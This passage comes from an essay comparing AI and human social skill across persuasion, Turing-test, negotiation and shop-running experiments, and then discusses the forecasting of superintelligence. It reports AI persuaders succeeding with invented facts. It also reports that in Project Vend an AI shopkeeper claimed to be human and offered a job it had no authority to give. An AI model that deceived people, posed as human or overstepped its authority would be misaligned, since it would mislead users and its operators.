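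It is less clear whether we should count this persuasiveness as social skill. Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. A machine could therefore do well in this contest by inventing facts quickly. Some models were more accurate than the people, and others were far less so.

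Understanding the other person mattered less than we might expect. The human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. *Chatbots Win the Debate* (Bailey, 2025) describes a similar difference in style in an earlier study of online debates, where GPT-4 relied heavily on logic and factual knowledge, while people told more stories and expressed more support.

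Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had already found that AI was more persuasive than people who had money at stake. Part of the AI's advantage seemed to come from maximizers, which are emphatic words such as "completely". Hackenburg and colleagues found no support for this explanation in their data, because their AI models used fewer maximizers than people did.

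In another earlier experiment, reported in *This House Debates AI*, the model Llama 3.1 405B did about as well as 20 experienced debaters, winning 51.2 per cent of 100 formal debates against them. With only 100 debates, its true rate could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower. Five raters judged each debate, so the experiment measured who seemed to argue better, not whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

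### Donations and lasting effects

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations instead of opinions. After a chat of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

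The AI was therefore more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but this multiple is much less certain than the difference of 14.7 pence, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. With the same difference, the AI would be about eleven times as effective at the low end of that range and a little over twice as effective at the high end. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also a much smaller decision than signing up for a monthly donation.

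Most of the effects faded. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their attitudes again. After 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People from the fourth experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

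So an AI is better than these experts at changing a stranger's mind in one text chat, but only slightly better at making changes that last most of a year. The persuaders were all strangers to the participants, and a friend or a family doctor might do much better than either the AI or the experts.

### Passing as a person

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, who each try to convince her that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell which is which. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on this idea, ended in 2020 without awarding its grand prize, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023).

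In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, who took turns as interrogators and as the human competitors. Each interrogator had five minutes to chat with a person and a model. The researchers told some of the models to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

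| Machine | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

A perfect imitation of a person would win only half the time, because interrogators would have to guess. GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of the time, so interrogators could tell it apart from the real people quite well, but they mistook which was which. If they had always chosen the opposite of their first impression, they would have been right in 73 per cent of the games. GPT-4.5 matched interrogators' idea of a person better than actual people did, and an interrogator who learned this could identify the machine.

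The interrogators also weren't very good at telling people from machines. Almost a quarter of the time, they thought ELIZA was the human and a real person was the machine. They made small talk in 61 per cent of the games, but they were most accurate when they said something strange or used tricks such as telling the witness to ignore its instructions.

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. The model could evidently seem human already, but it needed a description of whom to imitate, and Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying out five sets of instructions. The test doesn't show whether a machine could keep seeming human for a month, or convince anyone who knew the person it was imitating. Seeming human is also only a small part of getting on with people, since tactless people seem human too.

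### Negotiation

In a negotiation, the machine has to influence someone who is also trying to influence it. The largest experiment on AI negotiators provides a lot of evidence about what works, but it didn't compare them with people. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for AI agents. The agents then negotiated with one another 180,098 times, for example over the price of a chair or the terms of a tenancy.

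Agents instructed to be warm did better overall than colder agents because they reached agreement more often, although they earned fewer points per deal. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 90 per cent of its negotiations and earns 45 points per deal, while a cold agent reaches a deal in 70 per cent and earns 55. The warm agent averages 40.5 points per negotiation and the cold one 38.5. Dominant agents also claimed more per deal but reached deals less often. This fits what researchers already believed about human negotiators.

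Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, argue that an AI agent can be very warm and very dominant at once, which few people can sustain. This could become an advantage over people, but a competition between AI agents can't show whether it does. When two sides haggle over a single price, whatever the buyer gains the seller loses, so if every negotiation ends in a deal, a group of experts negotiating with each other gets the same average result as a group of beginners. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, avoid this problem by comparing nine models with theoretically ideal play. The models reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of 9,840 negotiations, but we would need people's results on the same task to know whether the models do better than people.

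*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) does include people. In one of its tasks, the seller could accept no less than $225,000, and people settled around $230,000, the middle of the range of possible prices. Two small models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, tended to settle at about $225,000 whether they were buying or selling, and some AI sellers revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions. The paper also criticises the AI buyers for opening at $225,000, but that was the best price a buyer could get, so the bad negotiating was on the sellers' side. We can't conclude much about today's leading models from such small ones.

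*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and some specially built statistical programs on the same trading games. The larger language models made about the same total gains as people, though the people and the models played only within their own groups, not against each other. The language models preferred cautious trades, while people seemed to follow rules of fairness that the 2025 version of the paper calls "unwritten". The statistical programs gained the most by making aggressive offers, many of which the other players refused, so the games probably reward calculation more than tact.

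*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) summarises an experiment by Chen and Huang in which people bargained directly with language models. The people played retailers and negotiated price and quantity with an AI supplier. In most conditions the results resembled those of negotiations between people. The AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and conversation was most limited, with the two sides able to exchange offers only in a fixed format.

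### When people know it is a machine

A machine's results also depend on how people treat machines. Fu and colleagues tested this with a game in which two players divide 100 points. The first player proposes a split. If the second refuses, she makes a counter-offer, and if the first refuses that, he makes a final offer. If she refuses the final offer, both get nothing. Each refusal multiplies the value of the first player's share by 0.6 and the value of the second player's by 0.4.

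If two players cared only about points, we could work out what they would do by starting at the last stage. There, the first player could demand all 100 points, which would be worth 100 × 0.6², or 36, to him. In the second stage, the second player would have to offer him 60, because 60 × 0.6 is also 36. She would keep 40, worth 40 × 0.4, or 16, to her. So in the first stage he needs to offer her only 16 points, and she should accept. If a player offers much more than that, he probably cares about fairness or expects the other player to punish an unfair offer.

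Participants offered more points to another person than to a GPT-based AI. In one version of the game, the AI's points could increase another participant's pay. This didn't make offers to the AI significantly more generous, but it made people more willing to accept unfair offers from it. An AI negotiator's results therefore depend partly on whether people think another person benefits from them.

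Other experiments also find that people change their behaviour when they know they are dealing with an AI. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew that an AI was making the other side's decisions, and everybody ended up worse off. When people weren't sure whether an AI was deciding, they behaved normally. Schneier's *Human Trust of AI Agents* discusses a study of a game in which everybody picks a number and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins. Perfectly rational players would all choose zero. People chose lower numbers against language models than against other people, apparently because they expected the models to be rational. Vaccaro and Curhan describe the evidence on negotiation as mixed, since some studies find that people treat AI and human negotiators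 in much the same way.

It seems to matter less who wrote an argument. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which telling readers that an AI had written a message didn't make it less persuasive. This may be consistent with the bargaining results, because an argument can be good whoever makes it, whereas we usually think we owe fairness to people and not to programs.

Emotional support is probably more like fairness in this respect. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to, but they didn't know it was an AI. The ratings also reflected more than the quality of what it wrote, because people seem to feel better understood by someone who writes a lot and replies at once. In the earlier experiments, when the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, participants' ratings of how well it understood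 them fell by 6.8 points out of 100.

A machine rated as empathetic in a chat about a charity may still be unable to comfort a widow. She may care less about how a letter is worded than about whether a friend sat down to write it. If so, ratings by people who don't know the source will overstate how much an AI could comfort someone who knows it is an AI. If the raters do know, their scores will also reflect their opinion of machines in general. A fair comparison would test both conditions and ask people how they felt right after reading and again some weeks later.

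### When people try to take advantage

Running a shop is harder than the persuasion experiments, which gave the AI a single goal and a partner who wasn't trying to exploit it. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money, claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius".

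The second phase, described in Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025), went better. Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, and had better tools. It now had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and weeks with a loss became rare. But it was still very gullible. When an employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted to call the shop's new AI manager "Big Dawg", Claudius believed him without evidence. It then announced that a member of staff called Mihir was the actual chief executive. When an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the offer was below California's minimum wage.

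Anthropic had added the AI manager partly to stop Claudius giving things away. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and the number of refunds tripled. Both agents also agreed to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that American law bans such contracts. The manager ran on the same model as Claudius and missed many of the same problems. A human manager would probably have missed different ones, which is one reason two people can catch each other's mistakes.

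Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, so that they ran the business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, Claudius may have been able to see through its customers but not inclined to be firm with them. The shop's owner loses the same amount whether Claudius is fooled or too accommodating, but the remedy in the second case would be different training rather than greater intelligence.

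No human shopkeeper served the same customers, so we can't tell how much worse Claudius did than a person would have. Hardly any shopkeeper would be so easily confused about who the chief executive is, but Claudius's customers spent months trying to trick it for fun, which customers rarely do to a human shopkeeper. If an agent resists each trick with a probability of 99 per cent, and the tricks are independent, the chance that at least one in 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. So we can't judge how gullible an agent is from the tricks that worked unless we also know how many failed.

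Project Vend is the only one of these trials in which the same people dealt with an agent for months, so the customers had time to learn its weaknesses. They eventually tired of asking for discounts, but many moved on to other tricks. Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try, and they found their own ways to get free goods.

Agents did better when nobody was trying to trick them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them without asking again. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees thought the deals were generally fair, but one agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

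In two of the four versions of this market, some employees had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The employees didn't seem to notice the difference, since they rated deals by Opus and Haiku almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these two versions and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. If each person had chosen by tossing a coin, 17 or more would have picked Opus about one time in six.

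So satisfied customers aren't good evidence of a skilled negotiator. We also can't use the employees' satisfaction to compare Claude with a human agent, and no human agents took part. The employees were volunteers who worked for Claude's developer, so they were probably more patient with it than most people would be. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives an example that a less forgiving buyer might object to. Someone hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, and his agent bought one for $900 because the usual price was $1,000.

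### Ahead, behind or unknown

The table gives the results for each task. The models differ in age and quality, so results may be different with a newer model on tasks where an older or smaller one was behind.

| Social task | Machines compared with people | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a stranger's opinion in a text chat | Ahead of debaters and canvassers; level with coached debaters at human speed and length | Human persuaders had to type; most of the effect faded |
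| Winning a formal debate | Level | One older model and 100 debates |
| Raising a small donation | Ahead of canvassers | At most £1, and no detectable effect months later |
| Passing as a person for five minutes | Ahead with a persona, behind without one | Interrogators had little practice |
| Haggling over one price | Behind | Small models only |
| Trading with several players | Level | People and models played in separate groups |
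| Negotiating supplies directly with people | Mostly level, sometimes ahead | One business setting |
| Trading on someone's behalf | No fair comparison | No human agents; volunteers from the AI's developer |
| Running a shop | No fair comparison, but serious failures | No human shopkeeper; customers set out to trick it |
| Comforting someone, working in a team or keeping a friend for years | Not compared in these experiments | Empathy ratings came only from short chats with strangers |

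## Why are social skills harder to compare than other skills?

More experiments could fill many of the gaps in the evidence on how machines deal with people. But even a well-run experiment can leave it unclear whether the person or the machine has better social skills, for reasons that hardly arise when the two are compared on solving equations.

### The result depends on the partner

Suppose a person and a machine each negotiate with many partners, some trusting and some wary. The machine gains 8 points on average from a trusting partner and 3 from a wary one, while the person gains 6 and 5. If a share p of the partners are trusting, the machine averages 8p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 5p, and the person averages 5 + p. So the machine leads only if more than half of the partners are trusting.

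If 70 per cent of partners are trusting, the machine wins by 6.5 to 5.7. But in some experiments, people trusted the other side less when they knew it was an AI. Suppose that only 40 per cent of partners trust the machine once they are told what it is, while 70 per cent still trust the person. The machine negotiates exactly as before, but its average falls to 5, below the person's 5.7.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, define social intelligence as performance in a wide range of environments while interacting with other agents. They conclude that it is relative, because it can't be given a value until someone specifies who the other agents are and whether they are allies or rivals. Lions, for example, are good at predicting how zebras will move but may be worse with other prey. Legg and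 Hutter's universal measure doesn't avoid this problem, because randomly generated environments almost never contain anything like social behaviour, so testers have to add the other agents themselves.

*On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) identifies the choice of environments as the remaining difficulty. The choice is circular, because to pick challenging partners we have to know how socially intelligent they are, which is what the test is meant to measure. One proposal is to start with any mix of agents, test each of them among the others, give the successful ones more weight in the next mix, and repeat. This should produce skilled partners, but they may be nothing like people.

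The best reply is to fix a population of partners and report the result for that population. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that worked this way. Twenty-five teams submitted AI agents, all running on the same small model. The organisers wrote the situations, such as choosing a pub with friends or organising a strike, separately from the "background population" of other players. These players could be naively generous, stubborn, or cooperative only when others were. In some rounds the agent was in the minority among background players, and in others its copies formed the majority.

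The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from the worst possible score (0) to the best (1), and did worse when a situation called for persuasion or negotiation. Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the hidden ones, so success with familiar partners may have been a poor predictor of success with new ones. All the players were programs, but researchers could put a person in the visitor's place and compare her score with a machine's.

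This reply works well when we have a particular use in mind, such as a hospital that can sample its own patients. It works less well for social skill in general, because choosing how many partners of each kind to include means choosing weights. We can avoid that choice only if one side does better with every kind of partner. If the machine gained 5.5 from wary partners instead of 3, it would beat the person in any mix of partners. The population can also change in response to the machine. Once millions of people have negotiated with the same model, they will know how it tends to negotiate, and earlier results may no longer hold.

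### What counts as doing well?

A salesman talks a couple into buying a car they can't afford. He has persuaded them, but he hasn't served their interests, and he will lose their trust when they realize what happened. It isn't obvious whether he has shown good social skills.

By Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's standard, a manipulative car seller has shown social skill if his goal was to sell the car. They count only performance, and leave out traits such as generosity and openness unless these lead to better results. The contest that Smith and colleagues describe was mainly about mutual gains, so exploiting generous partners would have defeated its purpose. A skilled manipulator could therefore rank first by one standard and near the bottom by the other.

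People who care only about profit can still disagree about how to rank two car dealers. Suppose a dishonest dealer makes £1,000 from a customer who never comes back, while an honest one makes £400 on each of five cars that a customer buys over the years. The dishonest dealer is ahead after one sale and £1,000 behind after five. *M3-BENCH* (2026) tests AI agents in games with this kind of conflict between short-term gain and long-term relationships, and evaluates their reasoning and communication as well as their scores. Most comparisons of machines with people have involved a single conversation, which favours short-term gain.

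Serving people's interests is hard to score when their interests conflict. If one mediator reaches a settlement worth 9 to one side and 3 to the other, and another gets 5 for each, the first settlement has the higher total but the second is fairer. We also need some reason to think that a point is worth as much to one side as to the other. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding in advance which strategies were cooperative and scoring how many players followed them. That is reasonable in a game they designed, but the two sides in a real divorce may disagree about what counts as cooperation.

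A defender of the comparison can reply that a skill is different from how someone uses it. A burglar may be as good at opening locks as a locksmith. Testers could measure persuasion, benefit to the partner and later trust separately, and a machine that manipulated people well would score high on the first and low on the other two. I find this reply mostly convincing. It fails only if we insist on a single answer to who has better social skills, which a definition of superintelligence seems to require if it lists social skills as one field.

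### Standing, history and bodies

When a doctor tells a patient to stop drinking, part of the effect comes from her being a doctor. When she retires, she loses some of that influence, even though she is just as socially skilled as before. A shared past or a hand on someone's shoulder can add influence in the same way.

A February 2026 essay in The Conversation argues that human intelligence is "social, embodied and collective", and that AI systems respond to prompts without awareness, intention or accountability. Accountability matters because we have more reason to believe a promise from someone who will suffer for breaking it. A company may have to pay for its chatbot's broken promises, but the chatbot has no savings or reputation to lose in the way a person does.

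Some standing belongs to a role rather than an individual. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) points out that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. People could in principle give such a role to a machine. If they refused, the machine would have less influence than a human judge, but not necessarily less skill.

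Researchers can try to separate skill from standing by swapping who delivers each message. Suppose a clinic wants patients to take their medicine, and a nurse and a machine each write a message. The table gives the share of patients who take the medicine in this imaginary experiment.

| Who wrote the message | Nurse delivers it | Machine delivers it |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 60% | 40% |
| Machine | 65% | 45% |

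The machine writes better messages than the nurse, but she would seem more skilled in ordinary use, where each delivers their own message and she would get 60 per cent to the machine's 45. The machine's message does 5 points better than hers whoever delivers it, and having the nurse deliver a message adds 20 points whoever wrote it, so her lead comes entirely from being a nurse.

Real results would be harder to interpret. Telling a patient "You promised your daughter you'd take these" may work only if the speaker was in the room when the patient made the promise. The nurse's standing may also come partly from her skill, since patients trust her after years of good treatment. Removing all of that trust from the comparison would also remove some evidence of the skill that earned it. A better test would start both the nurse and the machine as strangers to the patients and run for months.

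We should subtract standing when we want to know how capable an intellect is, but not when we want to know whether a machine could take over the nurse's job, because the machine would have to replace her standing too.

### One person or many?

Nobody runs a hospital or builds a railway alone. Evans and colleagues say it is unclear what "human scale" means, because human intelligence is already a collective property. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy, and say that the system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

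Psychologists have tried to measure the intelligence of groups directly. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave small groups varied tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation, and found that groups that did well on one tended to do well on the others. They called the common factor c, by analogy with g. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, their two studies covered 192 groups, and c accounted for 43 to 44 per cent of the variance in the groups' performance. c correlated at only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence. Groups did better when members took more equal turns speaking and were better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes.

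If c is real, the social skills of a team's members may matter more than how clever they are, and testing a model by itself would tell us little about how well it would do in a team. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* reports that scores on the eyes test predicted collective intelligence as well in online groups as in face-to-face ones. Since people in a text chat can't see each other's eyes, the test presumably measures something broader than reading faces.

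The figure of 43 per cent misleadingly makes c look about as strong as g. The first of the two studies used five tasks, so the first component would have accounted for about 20 per cent of the variance even if the tasks had been unrelated. When Woolley's team later pooled 22 of its own studies, the average correlation between tasks was 0.27, well below the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of individuals' mental tests.

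Critics doubt that c exists. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples of groups. Woolley or her co-authors reproduced the factor in every attempt they made, while every attempt by independent researchers partly or completely failed. Across the studies that tested it, c correlated at 0.26 with performance on a further task, while members' average IQ correlated at only 0.06. The apparent advantage for c is uncertain, because the IQ figure comes from only five samples and three earlier meta-analyses had put the correlation between average IQ and group performance at 0.28.

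Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, analyse one of those samples more fully, 29 groups of students tested in 2016, and find that two factors fit the results better than one. They also cite researchers who attributed about 80 per cent of the differences in group scores to members' individual IQs. Their own sample is too small to settle the dispute. We can't yet assume that groups of people have a general ability comparable to g, let alone that groups of machines do.

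The unit of comparison is harder to choose for machines because we can copy them. Evans and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves, give each copy part of a task and combine the results. People need a lot of tact to divide up work, agree on who gets credit and keep everyone motivated. Copies of one model may need much less, so a machine with poor social skills by human standards might still work very well in large numbers.

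How much the copies gain depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose each copy answers 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. A majority vote of 101 copies will be right about 98 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 60 per cent of the time if they all make the same errors.

Having many agents doesn't seem to be enough to make a group collectively intelligent. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied MoltBook, a social network with over two million AI agents. They counted a group as collectively intelligent only if it did better than its best member could alone. Their own agents posed as ordinary users and posted hard exam questions, puzzles whose clues were scattered among several contributors, and simple counting games. The agents on MoltBook did far worse on the exam questions than a leading model working alone, and most posts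 in the counting games got no reply.

This is weaker evidence against teams of copies than it looks. When agents did respond to the scattered clues, they often combined them correctly, so Li and colleagues attribute the failure to lack of participation rather than lack of ability. Nobody had given MoltBook's agents a common goal or any reason to read each other's posts. Two million people browsing a website without a common goal might not do much better, and that wouldn't show that people can't run a company.

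We can compare AI with human intelligence on the same terms by testing one person against one model and a team of people against a team of models. The essay in The Conversation therefore goes too far when it calls such a comparison a category error on the grounds that human intelligence emerges from cooperation. *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* (2023) extends an earlier universal test for single agents to groups, scoring a group by the average reward its members collect across a set of test environments.

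We would still have to decide how many copies are a fair match for a team of five. If a copy costs £1 an hour and a person costs £50, five people cost as much as 250 copies. The people could beat five copies but lose to 250. Definitions of superintelligence don't specify whether to match by number or by cost. In 1998 Bostrom refused to count a company as an intellect, but in a later book he accepted many smaller intellects working together as one form of superintelligence.

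### Does social intelligence require feeling?

Some people think that social intelligence requires feeling something for others. If they are right, a machine without feelings would have no social intelligence, even if it comforted, persuaded and advised people better than any person does.

This doesn't seem to be how most people use the term. Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, surveyed 200 American adults in April 2026, and 89 per cent said they had dealt with an AI agent that seemed socially intelligent. These participants described what had made it seem so, and the rest said what it would take to convince them. The most common answers were:

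| What signals social intelligence in an AI | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Managing the flow of a conversation | 36% |
| Communicating like a human | 31.5% |
| Understanding the current situation | 30% |
| Recognising emotions | 29.5% |
| Expressing empathy | 27% |
| Offering help without being asked | 25% |

Nearly all the answers were about observable behaviour. Only two participants rejected the premise that an AI could be socially intelligent. One wrote that "a robot cannot feel things" and so could not help a person who was feeling something.

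The survey probably makes this view look rarer than it is. Before answering, participants read a definition that gave interpreting behaviour and adapting one's style as examples of social intelligence, which encourages people to think about behaviour. Only the 11 per cent who had never met a socially intelligent AI were asked what would convince them, a question to which "nothing" is a natural answer. Among all participants, 63.5 per cent agreed that current AI agents have social intelligence and 14.5 per cent disagreed, more than half of them strongly. Those who disagreed may have had reasons other than AI's lack of feeling.

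Participants were much less willing to say that AI agents act with purpose and follow their own intentions. Only about a third agreed, and this rating was the least closely related to their view of the agents' social intelligence. Many therefore seem willing to call an agent socially intelligent without believing that it has intentions of its own.

Social intelligence, as a skill, concerns what someone can do, and this is the best reply to those who say it requires feeling. A tired nurse who feels nothing for her tenth patient of the night may still calm him down. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also leaves open whether it is conscious, so requiring feeling in this one field would add a condition to the definition. However, people sometimes want the feeling itself, as a widow may want somebody to grieve with her. A machine that doesn't grieve lacks something she values, but it would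 be odd to call this a lack of skill.

### Chess, mathematics and management

A chess player's results also depend on the opponent, but a player who does better than her rival against weak opponents usually does better against strong ones too, so a single rating predicts most results. In the standard system, a player rated d points above her opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, or about 76 per cent if she is rated 200 points higher. A single rating could not describe the negotiators in our example, because the machine does better with trusting partners and the person with wary ones.

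Chess players also agree on what winning is, and a move is just as good whoever makes it. Mathematics is similar. A computer can check a fully formal proof without knowing who wrote it, and nobody thinks a proof is invalid because its author felt nothing. But mathematicians disagree about which theorems are worth proving, so mathematics has these problems too once we go beyond checking proofs.

Researchers could overcome some of the difficulties with social skills by sampling partners, swapping speakers and running longer trials, although this would be slow and expensive. The choice between one copy and 250 is a convention that testers can set for a given purpose, as long as they state what they have matched. But we can't determine by experiment whether a persuasive liar has better social skills than someone honest but dull, or whether comfort without feeling counts as comfort, because those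 disagreements are about what we value and what we mean by the words.

Management has nearly all the same problems. A manager's results depend on her staff, her authority and the rest of the company. Shareholders, employees and customers also want different things from her. If a machine ran a factory at a higher profit but half the workers resigned, people would disagree about whether it had managed the factory well.

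Scientific taste, the ability to tell which problems are worth working on, presents some of the same difficulties. When a famous biologist picks a problem, her choice attracts students and funding, so the problem may yield results partly because she picked it. A machine's equally good suggestion could look like a mistake because nobody worked on it. Researchers could test this by giving laboratories suggestions from both biologists and machines without identifying the source, but the results might take ten years.

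## How much do dates for superintelligence depend on what is meant by intelligence?

Forecasters have put dates on superintelligence for decades without agreeing on how to measure it. Without a theory of intelligence, they can predict something easier to measure, such as the speed of computers, or list the tasks a machine must do and predict when one will be able to do them. Either method may give the date of something other than superintelligence.

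### Counting the brain's operations

Bostrom argued in 1998 that superintelligence could arrive in the first third of the 21st century. He had no theory for comparing the intelligence of machines and people, so he estimated how much computing the human brain does and when computers would do as much.

Bostrom's upper estimate of the brain's computing power starts from its 10^11 neurons. Each has about 5,000 synapses (connections to other neurons), each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, and he took each signal to contain about 5 bits. Multiplying these gives 2.5 × 10^17 operations per second, which he rounded to 10^17. His lower estimate, 10^14, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who worked out how much computing a robot needs to detect edges as the human retina does, then scaled this up to the whole brain.

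The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Reaching the lower estimate of 10^14 would take about six doublings, or six years if speed doubled every 12 months and nine if it doubled every 18. Reaching the upper estimate of 2.5 × 10^17 would take about 17 doublings, or 17 or 26 years at the same rates. Bostrom therefore expected the hardware between 2004 and 2008 on the lower estimate, and between 2015 and 2024 on the upper one.

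He was right about the hardware. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 by October 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 in 2018. But in a postscript of 2005 Bostrom noted that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred, although computers had passed Moravec's estimate. (He had allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such machines.)

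The hardware arrived roughly when he predicted, but his predictions about software were less accurate. He guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain for programmers to copy its basic principles. He also thought that backpropagation, the usual way of training artificial neural networks, worked well for up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Much of the progress in AI has since come from backpropagation, which developers now use to train language models with billions of parameters.

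Copying the brain would avoid the need for a theory of intelligence, because a good enough copy would have tact and common sense even if nobody could say what intelligence is. Software that learns differently from the brain, by training on text, might not have them. We might know that it performs as many operations as a brain and still not know which human abilities it has.

Bostrom illustrates the same difficulty with whales and dolphins, which have much bigger cortices than people but lack human language and abstract understanding. He suggests that the difference could be quite simple, such as a lack of drive to learn about abstract relationships. Even if he is right, we couldn't have discovered this by counting operations.

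The count also depends on how much detail of the brain we have to copy. The Blue Brain project, which began in 2005, aimed to simulate neurons so closely that a whole brain would need about 2 × 10^19 operations per second. That is 200,000 times Moravec's estimate and would take 17 to 27 more years of doubling. We can't tell whether those years are necessary without knowing which details of the brain matter for intelligence, so we still need at least part of a theory of intelligence.

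In 2008 Bostrom explained that he had set out the case for superintelligence by 2033 without denying that there was a case against it, and that he put the probability below 50 per cent, so it would be unfair to call his forecast a failure.

In a blog post also called *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio responded to a January 2022 newspaper article's claim that AI could surpass the human brain by 2029 and be a billion times smarter by the middle of the century. He wrote that such predictions have no scientific basis, because research can stall for a long time on one problem and then speed up after a breakthrough. He was still confident that people can build machines smarter than themselves, though not that the machines could be wildly smarter. His objection to the dates would apply even if everybody agreed on a definition of intelligence.

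### What the current forecasts predict

Most forecasters now use lists of tasks or jobs. Metaculus, a website where anybody can submit forecasts, has one question about the first "weakly general" AI system and another about the first general one. In 2026 the median forecasts were 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030.

An early version of the easier question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, requires a single system that can:

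- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90 per cent on puzzles that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- do as well as the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, and explore all 24 rooms, in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

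According to the question, a typical college-educated person can easily do all of this. The system also has to be integrated enough to explain its answers or describe its progress in the game, so four separate programs packaged together would not qualify.

The other question sets harder conditions. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* (copy from March 2026), the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine. It must also be able to control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari, average at least 90 per cent on a large set of exam questions, and solve programming problems at the first attempt. For each of these tasks, there are people who can do it, but few could do all of them.

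The only social element in either question is passing as a person, which GPT-4.5 has already done in five-minute chats. A machine could meet every condition without ever settling a quarrel or working in a team.

Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. The median forecast is 28.1 months. Here, a superintelligent AI must be able to do anything that people could do in 2021, at least as well as the best people in each field. It may design other machines to help, such as one robot for football and another for brain surgery. This definition therefore covers every social skill, as well as many physical skills that Bostrom's definition doesn't mention.

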